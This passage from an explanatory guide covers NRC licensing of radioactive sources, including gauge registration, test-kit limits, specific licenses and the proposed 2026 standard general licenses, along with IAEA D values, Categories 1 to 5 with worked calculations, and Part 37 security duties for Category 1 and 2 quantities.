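| Cobalt-60 | 1 millicurie (37 million Bq) |
| Americium-241, or any other element heavier than uranium | 1 millicurie (37 million Bq) |
| Strontium-90 | 0.1 millicurie (3.7 million Bq) |
| Radium-226 | 0.1 millicurie (3.7 million Bq) |

For cesium-137 and cobalt-60, the registration level is a thousand times the exempt quantity. It is still too low to have much to do with severe injury, since the D value of cobalt-60 is about 800 times the registration level. The NRC was mainly worried about contamination. Some lost devices had gone to steel mills with scrap metal, where workers unknowingly melted them and contaminated the mill, the steel and the waste. The people exposed had generally received less than the public dose limit, but the NRC saw a potential for much larger doses. A working group of federal and state regulators chose the levels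 to identify the devices that would do the most harm if someone lost control of them.

Tritium is not on the registration list, so an exit sign containing 10 curies of it needs no registration. In 2000 the NRC expected that about 4,300 of its general licensees, roughly a tenth, would have to register.

Whether a device must be registered depends on the activity printed on its label. A cobalt-60 gauge labeled 1 millicurie still needs registration thirty years later, when about 2 percent of the cobalt is left. This rule is stricter than the hazard requires, but nobody has to calculate decay, and a device cannot come off the register while it is still installed.

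The NRC modeled the process on car registration renewal. Each year it sends the user the details it has on file, and the user checks them against the devices and their labels, corrects them and pays a fee. The fee is the same for one gauge as for fifty, but each address counts as a separate licensee. In 2000 the fee was $470, up from the proposed $420, because more states had taken over their own licensing, leaving fewer users to share the fixed costs.

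This kind of registration is a record and not a permission, since the user can have the device before the NRC knows about it. If a factory receives a gauge in early January, the vendor's report may not reach the NRC until the end of April.

### Laboratory test kits and other general licenses

Section 31.11 covers kits that use a small amount of radioactive material to test blood and other samples outside the body. Only physicians, veterinarians, clinical laboratories and hospitals may use them. The material must come in prepackaged units that each contain no more than 10 µCi of iodine-125, iodine-131, carbon-14, selenium-75 or cobalt-57, 20 µCi of iron-59, or 50 µCi of tritium.

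A laboratory may also have no more than 200 µCi in total of iodine, selenium, cobalt and iron in these kits at one location, which is twenty full units of iodine-125. Tritium and carbon-14, which emit only weak beta particles, don't count toward the total. The rules for gauges have no comparable limit on how many one site can hold.

Unless a laboratory already has a license for medical use, it must send in a form and receive a validated copy before it can accept any kits. The kits contain much less radioactive material than a factory gauge, but the material is not inside a device that a vendor has made safe for untrained people.

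A few other general licenses cover narrower cases. One lets anyone keep old radium products such as "healing pads" and the more radioactive luminous watches. Another lets anyone own byproduct material in any quantity, as long as they don't possess it. A leasing company could own a cobalt therapy machine under this license, but the hospital that uses it would need a specific license.

### Applying for a specific license

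Anyone whose material or use falls outside the exemptions and general licenses has to apply for a specific license. Applicants use NRC Form 313 to list each radionuclide, its chemical and physical form, the maximum amount they will possess at one time, and its intended use. They also name the people responsible for radiation safety and describe the training of those people and other workers, the facilities and equipment, the safety program, and the waste arrangements. For a sealed source, the applicant can usually give the manufacturer and model number, because a regulator has already evaluated the design and entered it in a national registry.

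The eCFR text of Part 30 lists the tests for approval in section 30.33. The Atomic Energy Act must permit the applicant's purpose. The equipment and facilities must be adequate to protect health and property, and the applicant must have enough training and experience for the proposed use. Some uses, such as radiography and medicine, have further requirements, and a few projects need an environmental review. If the applicant meets the tests, the NRC will issue the license.

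These tests require the reviewer to judge whether the applicant can safely handle the material in the proposed building, and they set no threshold in becquerels. A larger amount or a more easily dispersed form calls for better facilities and more experience. Other rules set fixed quantities that trigger extra duties.

#### Emergency plans

The emergency-plan rule applies to unsealed material, to foils and plated sources, and to material sealed in glass, above a set quantity for each radionuclide. An applicant who wants more than that quantity must either write an emergency plan or show that even the worst release would give nobody outside the site more than 1 rem, or 5 rem to the thyroid.

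To show this, the applicant may argue that the material is in separate places, so only part of it could escape in one accident. It may also point to the packaging, the material's low solubility or the design of the building. Two companies holding the same amount of radioactivity can therefore have different duties.

The company must give local emergency services 60 days to comment on its emergency plan before submitting it. It must also test communications with them every quarter and hold an exercise every two years, with a scenario that most participants don't know in advance. If it declares a real emergency, it must notify the NRC within an hour.

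#### Money for clean-up

Some licensees must set money aside, or have a bank or parent company guarantee it, so that taxpayers don't pay to clean up a contaminated building if the licensee goes bankrupt. The rule covers only radionuclides with half-lives over 120 days, because shorter-lived ones decay within a few years. A table in Part 30 gives a base value for each radionuclide, and a licensee's obligation depends on how many times that value its license permits. The amounts below are from eCFR's *Financial assurance and recordkeeping for decommissioning*. The last column applies them to cobalt-60, which has a base value of 1 µCi.

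| Form | Multiple of the base value | What the licensee must provide | For cobalt-60, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsealed | Over 1,000 | $225,000 | 0.001 Ci |
| Unsealed | Over 10,000 | $1,125,000 | 0.01 Ci |
| Unsealed | Over 100,000 | Funding plan based on a cost estimate | 0.1 Ci |
| Sealed | Over 10 billion | $113,000 | 10,000 Ci |
| Sealed | Over 1 trillion | Funding plan based on a cost estimate | 1,000,000 Ci |

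The requirement depends heavily on the material's form. A laboratory with a license for 0.002 curies of cobalt-60 in solution has to provide $225,000. A hospital with two million times as much, 4,000 curies sealed in a therapy machine, provides nothing under this rule. The solution can soak into floors and drains, while the sealed cobalt leaves no contamination as long as the capsule holds.

But disposing of a sealed source still costs money, and the rule does little to ensure that the owner can pay. The idle gauges that companies kept to avoid disposal costs were also sealed sources.

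The duty depends on the amount the license permits, even if the licensee holds less, so applicants have a reason to request no more than they need.

#### Limits and inspections

The license restricts the holder to the material, amounts, places and purposes written in it. Changing any of these usually requires an amendment, and the holder cannot transfer the license without the NRC's written consent. The NRC can add conditions later, and it inspects licensees to check that they comply. Additional security rules apply to Category 1 and Category 2 quantities.

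### How to tell which license applies

A device's label is the best place to start when working out which license applies. Vendors must state on the label of each generally licensed device that a general license covers it. If that statement is missing, the user probably needs a specific license, even if the device looks identical to a generally licensed one.

The user should then check where the device came from, because the general license in section 31.5 covers only devices obtained from a licensed vendor or through a permitted transfer. Which license applies also depends on who uses the material and for what purpose. A general license lets a clinical laboratory use a test kit on a blood sample, but not give the kit's contents to a patient.

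A user needs to know the activity to tell whether a gauge must be registered or whether a test-kit unit is small enough for a general license, but activity alone does not determine whether a gauge needs a general or a specific license.

### A factory chooses a gauge

Suppose a factory wants a gauge with 5 curies of cesium-137, the typical source in the earlier table, to measure the level in a closed tank. A vendor offers one model under a general license and a similar one under a specific license. The general license would require registration, since 5 curies is 500 times the threshold for cesium-137. The specific license would carry the usual duties for fixed gauges, which the NRC has collected in a proposed rule. The duties under the two licenses compare as follows.

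| | General license with registration | Specific license |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | No application | Application, fee and review |
| People | One person responsible for compliance, with no set training | Radiation safety officer and authorized users with suitable training and experience |
| Leak tests | Every six months, or as on the label | Every six months, or as in the device's registry certificate |
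| Shutter tests | Every six months, or as on the label | Every six months |
| Inventory | Yearly, when registering | Every six months |
| Workers' doses | No monitoring duty | Monitoring, or a written evaluation showing that it is unnecessary |
| Procedures | Instructions on the label and in the manual | Written operating, emergency and security procedures |
| Installing, moving and repairing the gauge | Manufacturer or other licensed company, unless the label allows the user to do it | Manufacturer or other licensed company, unless the license allows the factory's own staff to do it |
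| Adding a site | Separate registration and fee | License amendment |
| Clean-up money | None | None: the duty starts at 100,000 Ci for sealed cesium-137 |

A factory with one or two gauges and no radiation specialist will normally prefer the general license. The specific license makes more sense for a plant that has many gauges and wants its own staff to move them, or that already has a specific license for something else. A plant with a specific license can bring a generally licensed gauge under it by relabeling the gauge and reporting the transfer.

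The cesium is equally dangerous under either license, but a general license relies more on the device for protection and less on the people around it. That works well only while the device stays on the tank.

### The proposed standard general licenses

In May 2026 the NRC proposed five "standard general licenses," a category between general and specific licenses. It had found that many specific licenses for routine work are almost identical apart from the people and places named in them, with portable gauges as the main example. The new licenses would cover fixed gauges, portable gauges, certain medical uses, certain analytical equipment, and laboratory tests. The medical license would cover common diagnostic scans with technetium-99m and a few other radionuclides, but not PET scans or mobile services.

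A user would send in a registration form at least 30 days before getting any material, pay a fee and certify that it understands the requirements. The NRC would return the form with a registration number, and that would be the license. Users who prefer a specific license could still apply for one.

Most of the duties in the right-hand column of the table above would remain. The user would still need a safety officer, authorized users, leak tests and inventories every six months, and would face the same inspections. The user would save by paying lower fees and by notifying the NRC of changes instead of requesting amendments, as Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* also explains.

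A holder would have to stay strictly below the Category 2 threshold and below the quantities that require clean-up funding or an emergency plan. Five of the 5-curie cesium gauges would be just under the Category 2 threshold, and a sixth would put the factory over it.

#### Test kits, clean-up values and idle gauges

The same proposal would raise the test-kit limits from 50 to 1,000 µCi per unit for tritium and from 10 to 100 µCi for carbon-14, selenium-75 and cobalt-57. The existing limits are odd, since anyone may have 1,000 µCi of tritium without a license as an exempt quantity. The higher limits would help less with selenium and cobalt, because the NRC would keep the 200 µCi total for a location. A laboratory could have only two units of either at the new limit at a time.

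The NRC would also raise many of the base values behind its clean-up funding requirements, using the same labeling table as in the dispute over exempt quantities. The case for an increase is strong for germanium-68, which hospitals use to produce gallium-68 for scans. Germanium-68 has no base value of its own, so a very low default applies, and a hospital with more than 10 millicuries needs a full funding plan. In 2015 the NRC's medical advisory committee concluded that this requirement was keeping useful scans from patients. The new value would be a hundred times the current default.

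For seven radionuclides, including americium-241 and plutonium-239, the values in the labeling table are lower than the current ones, and the NRC would keep the current ones. It argued that nobody with these materials had lacked the money for clean-up since the rules began in 1988. That is a fair reason not to tighten the rule, but it means the NRC would adopt the labeling values only where they reduce the burden.

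For ordinary generally licensed devices, the NRC's proposal would extend the time limit on idle ones from two years to three and reduce checks on those held for future use from four a year to two. The NRC pointed out that specific licensees check their sources only twice a year, although many of those sources have fewer built-in safety features. But specific licensees have trained safety officers. Quarterly checks were required because users without a safety officer forget about idle devices, and the NRC doesn't explain why that has changed, beyond saying that these users generally keep adequate track of their devices.

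#### The case for and against

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh called the proposal "a smarter, more modern approach to regulation" (*NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials*, Nuclear News, 2026). The NRC estimated that the whole package would save industry, the states and itself a net $2,987,000, which is only about $130 for each materials licensee in the country. The estimate is uncertain because the NRC was still asking commenters how many users would switch to the new licenses.

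The main objection is that people and places are the parts of a routine license that most need checking. A reviewer now checks the safety officer's training before the company gets its gauge. Under the proposal, the company would appoint the officer and keep the records for an inspector to read later. The NRC is also reconsidering how often it inspects, so the first check could come years after the gauge arrives. The current review has had weaknesses too, so it is harder to say how much protection would be lost.

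The risk seems small for fixed gauges, since many similar devices already operate without any review of the user. Portable gauges are a harder case because they are easy to steal or lose, although users would still have to secure them with two independent physical barriers.

The NRC also asked for views on dropping a reporting requirement, a change it had considered and left out. Users must currently report within 24 hours if a fixed gauge's shutter sticks open, even if open is its normal working position and the user finds no hazard. Dropping these reports would save paperwork, but a shutter that cannot close is a problem when someone has to work inside a tank fitted with the gauge.

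The effect of the new licenses would depend heavily on the states, which regulate most licensees. Agreement States could choose whether to offer the licenses, but they would have to accept them as proof that a buyer may receive material and recognize them when holders licensed elsewhere come to work in the state.

In September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance gave March 31, 2027, as the date for the final rule, which is four months after the deadline in Executive Order 14300. The NRC proposed that the rule take effect 30 days after publication, so on that schedule the new licenses would be available from about the end of April 2027.

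## How to place a source in IAEA Categories 1 to 5

The IAEA categories, unlike US licenses, start from the radioactive material alone. A regulator divides the source's activity by the D value of its radionuclide, compares the resulting ratio with a table, and then considers whether the source's use makes it more or less dangerous than the ratio indicates.

### How the IAEA derives a D value

D values come from emergency planning. In 2002 the IAEA published requirements for radiological emergencies that included special arrangements for any "dangerous source," meaning one that could cause severe deterministic effects if not under control. To apply that definition, planners needed a figure in becquerels for each radionuclide. *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (IAEA, 2006) gives the full calculation, which has four steps.

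The first step is to choose which injuries to prevent. An injury counts as severe if it kills, threatens life or permanently reduces someone's quality of life. Reddened skin doesn't count, but dead tissue in a hand does, because the person may lose the use of the hand. An underactive thyroid also counts because, although it is treatable, the patient often has to take hormones for life. The IAEA left out non-fatal harm to a fetus, which can occur at much lower doses. Including it would have made the limits for external radiation about ten times stricter, which the IAEA considered too cautious because accidents rarely involve a woman at the most sensitive stage of pregnancy.

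The second step is to set a reference dose for each injury. The main ones, from the IAEA's 2005 guide, are as follows.

| Part of the body | Reference dose | Injury to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow | 1 Gy within 2 days, or within 100 hours for a source too big to carry | Life-threatening damage to blood formation |
| Lungs, from beta or gamma radiation | 6 Gy within 2 days | Fatal inflammation or scarring |
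| Lungs, from alpha radiation | 25 Gy within a year | Fatal inflammation or scarring |
| Thyroid | 5 Gy within 2 days | Lasting underactivity |
| Tissue close to a source | 25 Gy at a depth of 2 cm, or 1 cm in the hand | Death of the tissue |

These doses are fairly cautious, since most people would survive one gray to the marrow. The IAEA chose that figure because international standards call for emergency action at that level to prevent early deaths. The figure for alpha radiation in the lungs comes from experiments on beagles.

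The third step is to estimate the dose that each unit of activity would deliver in a fixed set of exposure situations. In the external ones, a person carries an unshielded source or spends time near it. In the internal ones, the material has escaped from its capsule, and people inhale it, swallow it or get it on their skin. (Skin contamination is strictly an external exposure, but the IAEA groups it with the others because it also requires an escape.) For each situation:

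dangerous activity = reference dose / dose per unit of activity

Suppose 1 TBq of some radionuclide would give the marrow 5 Gy within two days. The reference dose is 1 Gy, so the dangerous activity in that situation is 1/5 = 0.2 TBq.

The last step is to take the lowest result. The IAEA writes D₁ for the lowest figure with the material still in its capsule and D₂ for the lowest figure after an escape, so

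D = the smaller of D₁ and D₂

D₁ is the smaller figure for cobalt-60, cesium-137 and iridium-192, because their gamma rays can injure someone from outside the body. For americium-241, D₂ is smaller by a factor of more than a hundred. Tissue damage from a source close to the body sets the D value for 266 of the 369 radionuclides that the IAEA analyzed.

Some radionuclides decay into others that are more dangerous. The IAEA therefore bases the D value on the most hazardous mixture that could form within ten years, but expresses it as the activity of the original radionuclide at manufacture, so users don't have to work out what else has built up inside the capsule.

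### How far to trust the values

The IAEA gives D values to one significant figure, and even that may overstate their precision. The IAEA estimates that different data and assumptions could easily change the results by a factor of ten or more.

As a check, the IAEA compared two methods of setting reference doses. The first, which it had used for the 2003 categories, relied on expert judgment to choose doses just below the level at which injuries begin. The second used statistical models to estimate the dose at which 5 percent of people would be injured. The methods agreed closely for external radiation, but the first often gave lower values for material inside the body, and the IAEA kept these.

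The IAEA mistakenly overstated how closely the two methods agree. It wrote that no D₂ value from the first method was more than five times lower than its counterpart from the second, but its table gives values of 50 and 900 TBq for carbon-14, a factor of 18, and 60 and 500 TBq for nickel-63. These differences have little practical effect because they are on the safe side and hardly any real source comes near either limit.

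Accidents with lost and stolen sources are a better test because they show what has happened to people. The weakest source known to have caused severe injury by accident through external exposure contained 0.12 to 0.16 TBq of cesium-137, just above the D value of 0.1 TBq. In the IAEA's list of such accidents, the lowest activity that killed anyone was about 12 times the D value. The list does not cover medical accidents. In one of those, a patient died after an iridium source with less than twice the D value stayed inside her body for four days. Overall, the record is consistent with serious injury becoming possible at around D and death at around ten times D, but there are few cases.

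A D value is therefore a rough marker of danger, not a safe limit. Working backward from it to the dose from a particular source is unreliable, because the published table does not show which injury or situation determined each value.

### What the categories leave out

The IAEA left cancers that develop later out of the D values because immediate injuries would overshadow the added cancer risk in the short term, and because sources in higher categories generally carry more of both risks. That is reasonable for ranking strong sources but less helpful in Categories 4 and 5, where immediate injury is unlikely and cancer is most of the remaining risk.

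The IAEA explains in a footnote that its descriptions of the two lowest categories ignore delayed health effects. To make this clearer to the public, Jamaica's government put a warning in the descriptions themselves that exposure may have such effects (*Categorization of Generators and other Radiation Sources*, 2025).

The IAEA also left economic and social damage out of the categories, and was later criticized for it. It left them out because nobody had a method for measuring such damage and comparing it between countries. Clean-up costs, for instance, would depend on where the accident happened, so the same source could belong in different categories in different countries.

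Intentional doses to patients don't count either, although the sources that deliver them are categorized. The scheme excludes some materials and equipment, including X-ray machines, nuclear material such as plutonium for reactor fuel, and packages in transport, which have their own rules. The IAEA also warns against relying on the categories to choose a disposal method, because half-life and chemistry matter more once a source is waste.

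### Finding the category

A regulator or user places a source by dividing its activity, A, by the D value for its radionuclide, with both in terabecquerels. The table below shows the category for each range of A/D ratios and what that category means for someone near the source without shielding.

| Category | A/D ratio | IAEA description | What an unshielded source could do | Common examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
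| 1 | 1,000 or more | Extremely dangerous | Handling it for more than a few minutes would probably cause permanent injury. Being close for a few minutes to an hour would probably be fatal. | Cobalt therapy machines, sterilization plants |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Very dangerous | Handling it for minutes to hours could cause permanent injury. Being close for hours to days could be fatal. | Industrial radiography cameras |
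| 3 | 1 to under 10 | Dangerous | Handling it for some hours could cause permanent injury. Being close for days to weeks could be fatal, but this is unlikely. | Fixed gauges with strong sources |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Unlikely to be dangerous | Handling it for many hours, or being close for many weeks, could cause temporary injury, but this is unlikely. | Portable gauges, static eliminators |
| 5 | Under 0.01, but above the exemption value | Most unlikely to be dangerous | It could not permanently injure anyone. | X-ray fluorescence analyzers |

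The next table gives D values for some common radionuclides, with the activities at which Categories 2 and 1 begin.

| Radionuclide | D value (TBq) | Category 2 begins at (TBq) | Category 1 begins at (TBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Americium-241 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Iridium-192 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Cesium-137 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Tritium | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |

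#### Why the lines are where they are

The line at 1 comes directly from the D value, since a source above it can cause severe injury. The line at 10 also has a medical basis, because the IAEA concluded when it developed the D values that a source at ten times the D value could give someone a life-threatening dose in a fairly short time.

The other two lines rest more on judgment. The IAEA drew one at 1,000 because the largest sources would otherwise have shared the category above 10 with much weaker ones used inside hospital patients. It added the line at 0.01 because so many different sources were below 1. It based both on operating experience and the lessons of past accidents.

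The IAEA chose five categories as a compromise. Countries might have split fewer categories in their own ways and lost the common scale, and more categories would have implied more precision than the data allow. In its 2003 document, the IAEA therefore discouraged regulators from subdividing the categories but let them combine categories where useful.

#### Adjusting for how people use the source

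The IAEA then reviewed each common use and moved some sources up or down. It considered how easily a source can be moved, what kind of work it is used for, and how often similar sources have been in accidents. It also tried to keep all sources with the same use in one category. The table shows some of the results.

| Source | Typical A/D ratio | Category from the ratio | Category the IAEA recommends |
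|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium-137 cancer therapy machine | 190 | 2 | 1 |
| Iridium-192 for high-dose treatment inside the body | 2.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Ytterbium-169 radiography camera | 0.62 | 4 | 2 |
| Americium-241/beryllium tool for surveying oil wells | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Krypton-85 thickness gauge | 0.0012 | 5 | 4 |

The ytterbium camera moves up two categories because industrial radiography has a poor accident record. Workers regularly move the source out of its shielding to take an image, and a mistake then can expose them directly. The higher category makes sense for deciding how closely to supervise radiography companies, but it describes the source less well. The ratio of 0.62 means the activity is below the D value, while the public description of Category 2 mentions possible death within days.

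The IAEA adjusted fixed level gauges in the opposite direction. A few that use cobalt-60 have ratios just above 10, but the IAEA put the whole group in Category 3 because most are weaker and people rarely have access to the strong ones.

Some sources have no recommended category, so the regulator has to decide case by case. Sources for calibrating instruments are one example, because they range from very weak to over 100 TBq. Old plutonium-powered pacemakers are another. They have a typical ratio of 1.9, which alone would put them in Category 3, "dangerous," although they were designed to be implanted in patients for years. The ratio reflects what the plutonium could do if it escaped from the capsule built to contain it.

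National regulators can adjust the category further, for example if a source is used in a harsh environment or its chemical form makes a leak more serious. If they don't know what a source is for, as can happen at a border, they can use the ratio alone. Both approaches follow the guide, so two regulators can correctly put the same oil-well tool in different categories. Anyone who quotes a category should say whether it comes from the ratio or from the recommended list.

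### Three worked examples

#### A smoke detector

A household detector contains 37,000 Bq of americium-241, or 0.000000037 TBq. The D value is 0.06 TBq, so

A/D = 0.000000037 / 0.06 ≈ 0.0000006

This is far below 0.01, so the detector cannot be higher than Category 5. Because its activity exceeds the IAEA's general exemption value, it belongs in Category 5 unless the regulator has exempted the product, as the NRC has.

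#### A radiography camera

A typical camera for inspecting welds contains 100 Ci of iridium-192, or 3.7 TBq. With a D value of 0.08 TBq,

A/D = 3.7 / 0.08 ≈ 46

The camera is in Category 2, which agrees with the IAEA's recommendation for radiography.

Iridium-192 has a half-life of only 74 days, so the ratio falls quickly. The time a source takes to decay to a given line is

t = T × log₂(R / L)

where T is the half-life, R is the present A/D ratio and L is the ratio at the line. For the line at 10, this gives 74 × log₂(46.25/10) ≈ 163 days. After a little over five months, the ratio is therefore in the Category 3 range. It drops below 1 after about 409 days.

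The result depends slightly on the units. The official values are in terabecquerels. The IAEA's table also gives values in curies, but it rounds the start of Category 2 for iridium from 21.6 Ci to 20 Ci. A user who relied on the rounded figure would put the crossing about eight days later.

Decay may not change the category if the regulator follows the recommended list, which keeps radiography sources in Category 2 even when their ratios are as low as 2.3. That approach is simpler to administer, because nobody has to reclassify a camera midyear and again when the company fits a fresh source. A regulator who uses the current ratio judges the hazard more accurately but has to rely on the user's decay calculations and records.

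#### A cobalt therapy machine

A typical machine contains 4,000 Ci of cobalt-60, or 148 TBq, and the D value is 0.03 TBq:

A/D = 148 / 0.03 ≈ 4,900

This is nearly five times the Category 1 threshold. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years, so the ratio takes about 12 years to fall below 1,000, about 47 years to fall below 10, and nearly 65 years to fall below 1, the level below which the source could no longer be expected to cause severe injury. A hospital may stop using the machine long before then because treatments take too long with a weak source, but the source can still be very dangerous to someone who finds it.

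### Adding sources together

Several sources in one place can be more dangerous than any one of them, because a single theft, fire or mistake could involve them all. The IAEA lets regulators treat such a group as one source. If all the sources contain the same radionuclide, the regulator adds their activities and divides by the D value. If they contain different radionuclides, adding becquerels would be misleading, so the regulator adds the ratios instead:

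total A/D = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + …

where each A is the total activity of one radionuclide and each D is the D value of that radionuclide. (The subscripts here number the radionuclides and have nothing to do with the D₁ and D₂ used to derive a D value.)

Suppose a company stores 0.6 TBq of cesium-137 beside 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60. The cesium has a ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and the cobalt a ratio of 0.2/0.03 ≈ 6.7, so each is in Category 3 by itself. The ratios add up to 12.7, which puts the two together in Category 2.

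The same calculation can use the Category 2 thresholds directly. They are ten times the D values, or 1 TBq for cesium and 0.3 TBq for cobalt:

0.6/1 + 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.6 + 0.67 = 1.27

If the total is 1 or more, the group is in Category 2. This is the sum-of-fractions rule, which the NRC also uses for mixtures of exempt quantities. Each fraction is the share of the threshold that one radionuclide uses up. The company's cobalt uses two-thirds of the threshold, and its cesium uses more than the remaining third. In the United States, reaching Category 2 brings additional security duties.

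The total changes as sources decay and as the company adds or removes them. The cobalt decays much faster than the cesium, and if both sources stay in the store, the total falls below 10 after a little over three years. If the company moves either source to a separate site, the remaining one is back in Category 3. The group's category can therefore change over time, and the company needs an up-to-date inventory to know it.

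In the radiography example, an iridium source that has just decayed below the Category 2 line still adds nearly 10 to the total if the company keeps it beside a fresh one. A single device can also contain several sources. The portable gauge for soil moisture and density has a cesium source with a ratio of 0.004 and an americium/beryllium source with a ratio of 0.032. Their sum of about 0.035 puts the gauge in Category 4, although the cesium source alone would be in Category 5.

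#### When to add

The arithmetic is simple, but deciding which sources to count together is harder. The IAEA's examples are sources in the same room or building during manufacture, or in the same enclosure in storage. It doesn't specify how close the sources must be, and it lets regulators add sources together but doesn't require it.

At the factory in the previous section, a sixth cesium gauge would push the total over the Category 2 threshold only if the regulator counts the whole site. If the gauges are bolted to tanks in separate buildings, a single accident is unlikely to involve all six, and the regulator could reasonably count each building separately. If the factory later moves them all into one storeroom, the case for counting them together becomes much stronger, although the total activity on the site is the same.

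The IAEA also points out that a group of sources can have different safety implications in manufacture and in use. A company that makes level gauges may have dozens of sources, some not yet inside a finished device, while its customer has one or two inside heavy shielding. The recommended category for level gauges applies to the customer's situation, so the regulator should assess the manufacturer separately.

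### From three categories to five

The scheme began with a September 1998 conference in Dijon, France, on lost and poorly controlled sources. A year later the IAEA's Board of Governors approved an action plan that called for a way of ranking sources. The agency gave the ranking priority because other parts of the plan depended on it.

The first version, the IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000), had only three categories and no formula. It assigned whole groups of sources to categories by judgment, after considering five kinds of information: the radiation itself, the form of the material, how people use the source, how it could expose someone, and what happens to it at the end of its life.

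| Category in 2000 | Uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Industrial radiography, cancer therapy machines, irradiators |
| 2 | Treatment with sources inside the body, fixed gauges with strong sources, oil-well surveying |
| 3 | Fixed gauges with weaker sources |

Radiography was in the top category largely because of its accident record. Radiography sources had caused the most accidents, followed by cancer therapy sources. Operators' errors or failures to follow procedures caused three-quarters of the radiography accidents involving loss of control. The record supports the IAEA's argument that activity alone was not enough to rank sources, since therapy sources are usually far stronger but had fewer accidents.

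The earlier scheme listed a limited range of uses, excluded unsealed material, and had no method for categorizing a new kind of device or a mixed group of sources in a store. It also put all sources used for treatment inside the body in Category 2. Under the current scheme, these sources range from Category 2 to Category 5, because the highest A/D ratio among them is more than a million times the lowest.

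After a second conference, in Buenos Aires in December 2000, the Board asked the IAEA to reconsider its action plan, and the revised plan included a review of the categories. The agency was also revising its Code of Conduct and writing guidance on security, and both needed a scale that could cover any source. The 2003 document provided one based on the A/D ratio, with judgment used to adjust the resulting category.

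The IAEA first considered basing its ratio on the transport rules' existing limits for each radionuclide. It rejected these because they were designed for packages in transit, and some had artificial cutoffs for materials that emit beta particles. The D values suited the purpose better because they were already based on severe injury.

The new five-category scheme is clearer than the earlier one and covers more sources, but it measures a narrower kind of danger. It moved industrial radiography down to Category 2 and gave weaker sources two categories of their own. In 2000 the IAEA gave weight to whether an owner could afford to dispose of a source, but the factors it listed in 2003 do not include disposal. The earlier scheme also considered contamination, for example when a steel mill accidentally melts a source, while the new one excludes economic damage.

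In 2005 the IAEA turned the document into a formal safety guide with the same five categories and boundaries. But the D value for germanium-68, which hospitals use to check PET scanners, fell from 0.7 to 0.07 TBq. Even with the stricter value, the strongest scanner source in the IAEA's list has a ratio of about 0.005 and stays in Category 5.

The guide does not appear to have been revised since then. Its IAEA web page shows the 2005 version, and an August 2024 plan for new guidance on unsealed sources still lists it among the applicable guides (IAEA, 2024). The method doesn't depend on any particular device, so its age is not a serious problem. The list of typical activities is more likely to be out of date, because it describes sources in common use in 2004. For newer equipment, a regulator should calculate the ratio from the activity on the label instead of assuming the device matches an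 old entry.

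## Security and tracking for Category 1 and 2 sources

In the United States, a source's IAEA category makes little difference to its owner until the total activity reaches Category 2. Below that, licensees must generally lock up stored material and watch over the rest. From Category 2 upward, Part 37 of the NRC's regulations adds background checks, alarms, arrangements with the police, and controls on transfers and shipments. A separate rule requires each large sealed source to be listed in a national database.

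Part 37 replaced orders that regulators had issued to licensees after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC published it in March 2013 and gave its own licensees a year to comply, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 37*. The Agreement States had three years to adopt matching requirements. In a proposal to relax Part 37, the NRC (2026) estimated that the rule covers about 960 licensees, of whom some 260 may hold Category 1 quantities. The 960 make up about 4 percent of the country's materials licensees and include hospitals, radiography companies, oil-well surveyors and sterilization plants.

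### Which sources count together

Title 10, Part 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013), lists 16 materials and gives the IAEA's Category 1 and 2 thresholds for each. Tritium isn't on the list, so Part 37 doesn't apply to any amount of it.

A licensee with several sources adds up their fractions of the threshold, as in the earlier examples. The IAEA leaves open which sources belong in the sum. The NRC decides by barriers rather than distance, counting sources together if breaching a single barrier, such as a locked storeroom door, would give access to all of them.

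So the six 5-curie cesium gauges in the earlier factory example don't count together while they are on tanks in separate locked buildings, but they do in one storeroom, where their total of 1.11 TBq exceeds the 1 TBq threshold. Before a company new to Part 37 first brings a Category 2 quantity together, it must give the NRC at least 90 days' notice and have its background checks and security program in place. A factory that wants to take the gauges off its tanks for a renovation therefore has to plan their storage months ahead.

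The total can also change during a working day. Suppose a locked storeroom contains cesium at 0.6 of the Category 2 threshold, and a locked safe inside it contains iridium at 0.75. While the safe is locked, the licensee counts the two separately, and neither reaches Category 2. If the room and the safe are open at the same time, the total is 1.35. The NRC's *Radionuclides of Concern*, which dates from the orders before Part 37, tells licensees to calculate the total for both storage and active use and to use the larger.

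### Why the duties start at ten times the D value

In 2002 the NRC and the Department of Energy set up a working group on dirty bombs, devices meant to spread radioactive material. In its 2003 report, the group identified "quantities of concern" similar to the IAEA's Category 2 thresholds, according to the NRC's history of the tracking system. The NRC then adopted the IAEA's Category 2 thresholds so that American and international controls would match.

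The IAEA drew the line based on the risk of a life-threatening dose. There is a long-running dispute over whether license verification should start lower, at Category 3.

The similarity between the two sets of figures gives the line some support. But a dirty bomb would probably do most of its damage by contaminating buildings and land, and D values leave out economic damage. The IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* (2004) acknowledges in its preamble that the categorization "does not fully take into account the range of impacts" of an accident or attack. The line is therefore easier to defend as a common standard than as a measure of the harm an attack could do.

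### What Part 37 requires

Most of the duties begin at Category 2 and stay the same at Category 1. The table shows the main differences.

| | Category 2 | Category 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting removal of the material | Check every week that it is still there | Detect any attempt immediately |
| Before a transfer | Verify that the recipient's license covers the material | Also verify the delivery address |
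| Before a shipment | Agree on a latest arrival time with the recipient | Coordinate with the recipient and with each state on the route, and notify the NRC and the governors |
| During a road shipment | Constant control or surveillance, with package tracking if a carrier takes it | Continuous position monitoring from a control center |
| If a shipment goes missing | Tell the NRC within 4 hours | Tell the police and the NRC within 1 hour |

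#### Background checks

Anyone who works alone with the material needs a background investigation and approval as "trustworthy and reliable." The licensee makes this decision through a reviewing official who has passed the same investigation. The NRC only sends the person's fingerprints to the FBI and returns the results.

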